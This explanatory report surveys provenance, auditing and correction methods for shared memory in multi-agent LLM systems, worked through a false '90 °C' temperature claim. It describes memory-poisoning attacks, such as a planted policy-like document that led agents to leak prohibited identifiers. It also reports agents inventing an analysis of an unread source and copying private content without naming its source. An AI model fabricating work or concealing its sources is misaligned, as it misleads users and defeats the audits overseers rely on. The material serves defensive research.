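Agents often don't say what they are restating, so a record of which entries were in an agent's context when it wrote is useful. In B's case, the record would show that A's note was there when B wrote "90 °C". It wouldn't prove that B copied the note, but it would narrow the search for a parent to a few entries.

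In their survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues distinguish links that software records directly, links that a person or model infers later, and links that an agent declares. They consider declared links the weakest, since an agent can cite a passage that it never used. Software can record that B read A's note, but a person or model has to infer whether B's note depended on it, for example by running B again without A's note, and has to judge whether the web page supports "90 °C". More detailed logs would not answer either question, so Wang and colleagues suggest logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun tasks and on a consistent procedure for human annotators.

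### An audit table for the machine part

Suppose agent A read the web page and stored its note on day 1. B, C, D and E each retrieved the claim once and stored a restatement between days 2 and 5. F stored the datasheet figure on day 6. Agent G then searched for the temperature limit before each of eight oven runs, and each top-five search returned only the 90 °C notes. An audit on day 20 could produce this table:

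| Measure | "Rated to 90 °C" | "Rated to 70 °C" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches that returned the claim | 12 | 0 |
| Distinct readers | 5 | 0 |
| Entries | 5 | 1 |
| Distinct original sources | 1 | 1 |
| Last check against the original source | Day 1 | Day 6 |

The table is an illustration, not an established standard. It counts searches rather than returned entries because G's eight searches returned 40 entries, and counting those would exaggerate the claim's use even more. Where sources are partly independent, a team could replace the simple count with the effective number of sources.

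The 90 °C claim is worth checking first because twelve searches rest on one source that nobody has opened since day 1. This doesn't show that the claim is false, since agents can copy a true claim just as often. The last row also needs care, because a new check would only confirm that the web page says 90 °C.

### Provenance graphs and their weak points

The count of original sources depends on a provenance graph, which links each entry to the entries and documents it came from. MAP-Graph, the shared memory system by Wang and colleagues, uses such a graph to rank entries:

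score = similarity to the question × path trust

path trust = source trust × integrity × rewriting × permission × verification × writer

Source trust is the lowest rating among the original sources. Integrity starts at 1 and falls to 0.25 if any ancestor carries an "untrusted" or "poisoned" label, with other penalties for private and withdrawn material. The rewriting factor falls as agents summarise and restate the material. Permission is either 1 or 0. Verification adds a small bonus for highly trusted ancestors, and the writer's reliability is normally 0.95. The software caps the product at 1.

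Suppose the store rates the web page at 0.5 and labels it untrusted, and rates the datasheet at 0.9. Ignoring the bonus, A's note has a path trust of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.12, and F's note has a path trust of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. With the similarities from the earlier example, A's note scores 0.10 and F's scores 0.68, so F's note would rank above all five copies.

This depends on complete and correct records. If A's note had no recorded source, MAP-Graph would give it a default source trust of 0.80 and no penalty. The note's path trust would be 0.76, over six times as high as with the source recorded. A false label does similar damage. If a reseller's page is marked as official, every restatement of it inherits the page's high rating.

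Undeclared copying is less of a problem in MAP-Graph, which automatically links an agent's message to the entries the agent had retrieved. But this can create too many links. If F had retrieved A's note before writing up the datasheet, F's note would inherit the web page's low rating. Its path trust would fall to about 0.1, and the correction would rank no better than the error.

A perfect graph also cannot help when the original source is wrong. If the datasheet contained a misprint, the graph would lead to it, and every rating along the way would be high.

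### How well MAP-Graph worked in a controlled test

Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks from office work, software engineering and research. In each task, four agents took one turn each and then proposed an action. The system had to allow it, block it, ask for verification or remove restricted information. These are some of the results:

| Method | Task success | Exactly the right decision | Unsafe actions |
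| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared store ranked by similarity | 67.3% | 40.9% | 28.4% |
| Labels on each entry, but no links followed | 74.7% | 46.4% | 20.8% |
| MAP-Graph | 95.0% | 72.7% | 1.5% |
| MAP-Graph without path trust | 87.4% | 56.4% | 8.6% |
| MAP-Graph without the final check on actions | 69.4% | 42.6% | 27.0% |

The middle column is the stricter measure because task success counts any safe intervention when the action shouldn't go ahead. The last two rows suggest that the final check of an action's supporting entries and risk prevented more unsafe actions than the ranking did.

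Without its permission filter, MAP-Graph made the right decision more often (78.6%), but every observed attempt to read a restricted entry succeeded, a failure that decision accuracy alone would not have shown.

These figures come from a single run with one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. On a subset of 540 tasks with GLM-4-9B, the method that only read labels had the higher task success, 88.9% against 86.3%. The software also cleared the memory after every task, so the test doesn't cover errors that build up over weeks. Most importantly, the benchmark supplied the trust labels. The test shows that a system can make good use of correct labels, but a working store would need another source for them.

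### Letting agents open the source

A link also helps the agent that reads an entry. In the machine part example, G could follow the link from an entry that gives only "90 °C" to A's working notes and find the words "for short periods".

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, tested WikiTrace, a memory that links each lesson to a full record of the task it came from. The agent is prompted to open that record when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed task. Across eight sets of tasks, agents averaged 79.5 points without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links as well.

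On tasks the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5% of the time with WikiTrace. Some of the gain may have come from the instruction to check, which only the agents with links received. The memory also served a single agent and never changed during the test, so no copies could build up.

### Finding the entry behind a bad decision

Suppose G sets the oven to 85 °C and ruins the part. The log records which entries G read, but not which one changed its decision. An investigator can test an entry's influence by removing it and running the task again.

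*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. The software first reruns the task several times to confirm that the failure recurs in most runs. It then removes one entry at a time, starting with those that agents retrieve most often, and reruns the task after each removal. The first entry whose removal stops the failure is the suspected cause.

The researchers tested the procedure on teams of three agents that wrote financial or health-care reports from a shared store. A planted document, written like a company policy, led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the rules prohibited. The procedure found the planted document in 21 of 25 scenarios. In one of the other four, the failure didn't recur, so the researchers exclude it and report 21 of 24, or 87.5%. In the remaining three, the model kept adding identifiers after the document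 was gone, because earlier reports had filled the store with similar vocabulary.

The procedure raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 20%. An existing method that reads only the logs attributed the fault to the model in all 64 test cases. An organisation that believed this result might retrain the model and leave the document in place.

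Removing single entries works less well when a claim has copies. If the investigator removes A's note, G can still read the other four, and the datasheet note can move into the top five. If the datasheet note then changes G's answer, the investigator will blame whichever copy was removed first. Removing every note that traces back to the web page would be a better test, but it requires the lineage. Without it, there are 31 possible groups of the five notes to remove, and that number roughly doubles with each additional note.

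The investigator also has to recognise the failure. Software can easily detect a prohibited identifier in a report, but it can't detect that "90 °C" is wrong without having the right answer.

One failure after an agent reads a memory entry is weak evidence against that entry, because agents also fail by chance. When Lee and colleagues reran their agent without any memory, it failed on 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved. They also used an LLM to classify 355 failures on tasks that agents had solved three times without memory. The LLM traced 52% to a memory item that the agent had followed and found no link to memory in the other 48%.

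Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, consider it impractical to replay everything that follows an error in a long history, so their software has an LLM search a record of every memory operation for the step that went wrong. On 160 failures labelled by people, the best version found the faulty step in 46% of cases, compared with 19% for the same LLM reading the log directly. It found the step in 87.5% of failures from a plain RAG system but only 7.5% of those from a model with the whole history in its context. The software was also given the correct answer to each question, which a team investigating a real failure may not have.

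Ahad and colleagues also tried to spot harmful entries before a failure by flagging those retrieved for very different questions. In their test, this perfectly separated the planted documents from the harmless ones. The method would probably miss the 90 °C notes, which are retrieved only for questions about temperature, and it could flag a genuine safety rule that applies to every task.

### Correcting the copies as well

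Once a team knows that A's note is wrong, it has to find everything that agents derived from it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, describe a memory system that does this through recorded links. When someone withdraws an entry, the software follows the links to all its descendants and treats each according to its type:

| Type of descendant | Machine part example | What MemTX does |
| --- | --- | --- |
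| Belief | B concludes that the part can run at 85 °C | Withdraws it |
| Summary, profile or shared copy | A parts list that gives 90 °C | Blocks it until an agent rebuilds it from the remaining sources |
| Reversible action | An order that the team can still cancel | Records that someone must reverse it |
| Irreversible action | An oven run that ruined the part | Records the damage |

MemTX also delays irreversible actions while relevant entries are provisional. The researchers wrote 90 test cases, 60 of which contained a trap, such as a false tool result or an outdated entry that arrived late. MemTX succeeded in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the model, and beat eight alternatives with four of the five models. With the fifth, GPT-5.5, one alternative scored 78% against MemTX's 76%.

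In 24 more refund episodes, MemTX was the only system that never acted on a wrong value with any model. It completed all required rollbacks with four models and 96% of them with the weakest. Removing descendant repair lowered success in the main test by about 11 percentage points.

All of this relies on agents declaring what they copied. In one group of harder cases, an agent copied private content into a shared summary. GPT-5.5, for example, did so without naming the source. All nine systems, including MemTX, failed every case in this group with every model. Li and colleagues also checked 5.5 million possible states of the software and found no descendant that escaped repair, but the check covered only recorded links. If C and D hadn't declared that they copied A, their notes would stay in the store.

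A team could use the log of entries in view to find every entry written while A's note was in view, then recheck those entries instead of deleting them automatically. This would catch C and D, and it would spare F's note if F had merely seen the error.

*ChronoMem* (2026) instead proposes restoring the whole memory to an earlier version. Going back to the state before day 1 would remove all five 90 °C notes, declared or not. It would also remove the datasheet note from day 6, because ChronoMem keeps a single line of versions and discards the later ones after a rollback. Its tests used adapted benchmarks and didn't cover many users working at once.

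### What memory benchmarks measure

A high score on a standard memory benchmark is weak evidence that a system can tell frequent retrieval from good support. LoCoMo and LongMemEval test whether a system can find and reason about information from long conversations. MemoryAgentBench, which Lin and colleagues used to test CAMA, also includes facts that change over time. Deng and colleagues point out that such benchmarks measure the outcome and aren't designed to show where an error entered.

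These tests also grade answers against the conversation history. If someone in a test conversation says that a part tolerates 90 °C, a system that answers "90 °C" gets full marks, whether the speaker had read a datasheet or guessed. A system could therefore get a perfect recall score even if its memory store were full of errors.

Recall questions can also miss invented entries that nobody asks about. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models rarely stored such entries in normal use but did so more often over hundreds of consecutive updates. Accounting tasks were the most sensitive because one invented transaction usually made the final balance wrong. A question about a single transaction could easily have missed the invented one.

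Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets, and none tested the complete chain from a source through memory to an action. Their search was selective, so one that does may exist.

### What running systems have shown

Most evidence from systems in regular use comes from individual cases. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes records from one team of agents whose operator decides what becomes shared memory. Before the operator introduced this process, three plausible but false entries stayed in an automatic memory file until an audit found them.

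Errors continued afterwards. One agent invented an analysis of a source it hadn't read, and the operator responded by adding a principle that agents should abstain instead of making things up. By 26 April 2026, the system held 12 records of events and eight such principles. The records also show a failed version of the memory registry and the revision that replaced it, so the process made some errors easier to trace even though it didn't prevent them.

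The three false entries don't give an error rate, because nobody counted how many entries the audit could have covered. The rate would be 25% if there were 12 entries and 0.1% if there were 3,000. The records also don't show how often agents retrieved the false entries or acted on them.

Other observations have similar gaps. According to Ahad and colleagues, Microsoft's security researchers identified 31 companies in 14 industries that were trying to poison the memory of AI assistants over a 60-day period. This count doesn't show how many false claims agents believed. The coding-agent records that people labelled for GovMem came from real tools, but Qi and colleagues had deliberately picked difficult cases.

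A team could measure the problem in its own store by checking a random sample of retrievals against the best available sources. In the machine part store, a sample of entries would understate how often agents read the false claim, because 83% of the entries are false but all 12 searches for the temperature returned it. If a team checked 300 random retrievals and found no false claims, it could be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% of its retrievals return one.
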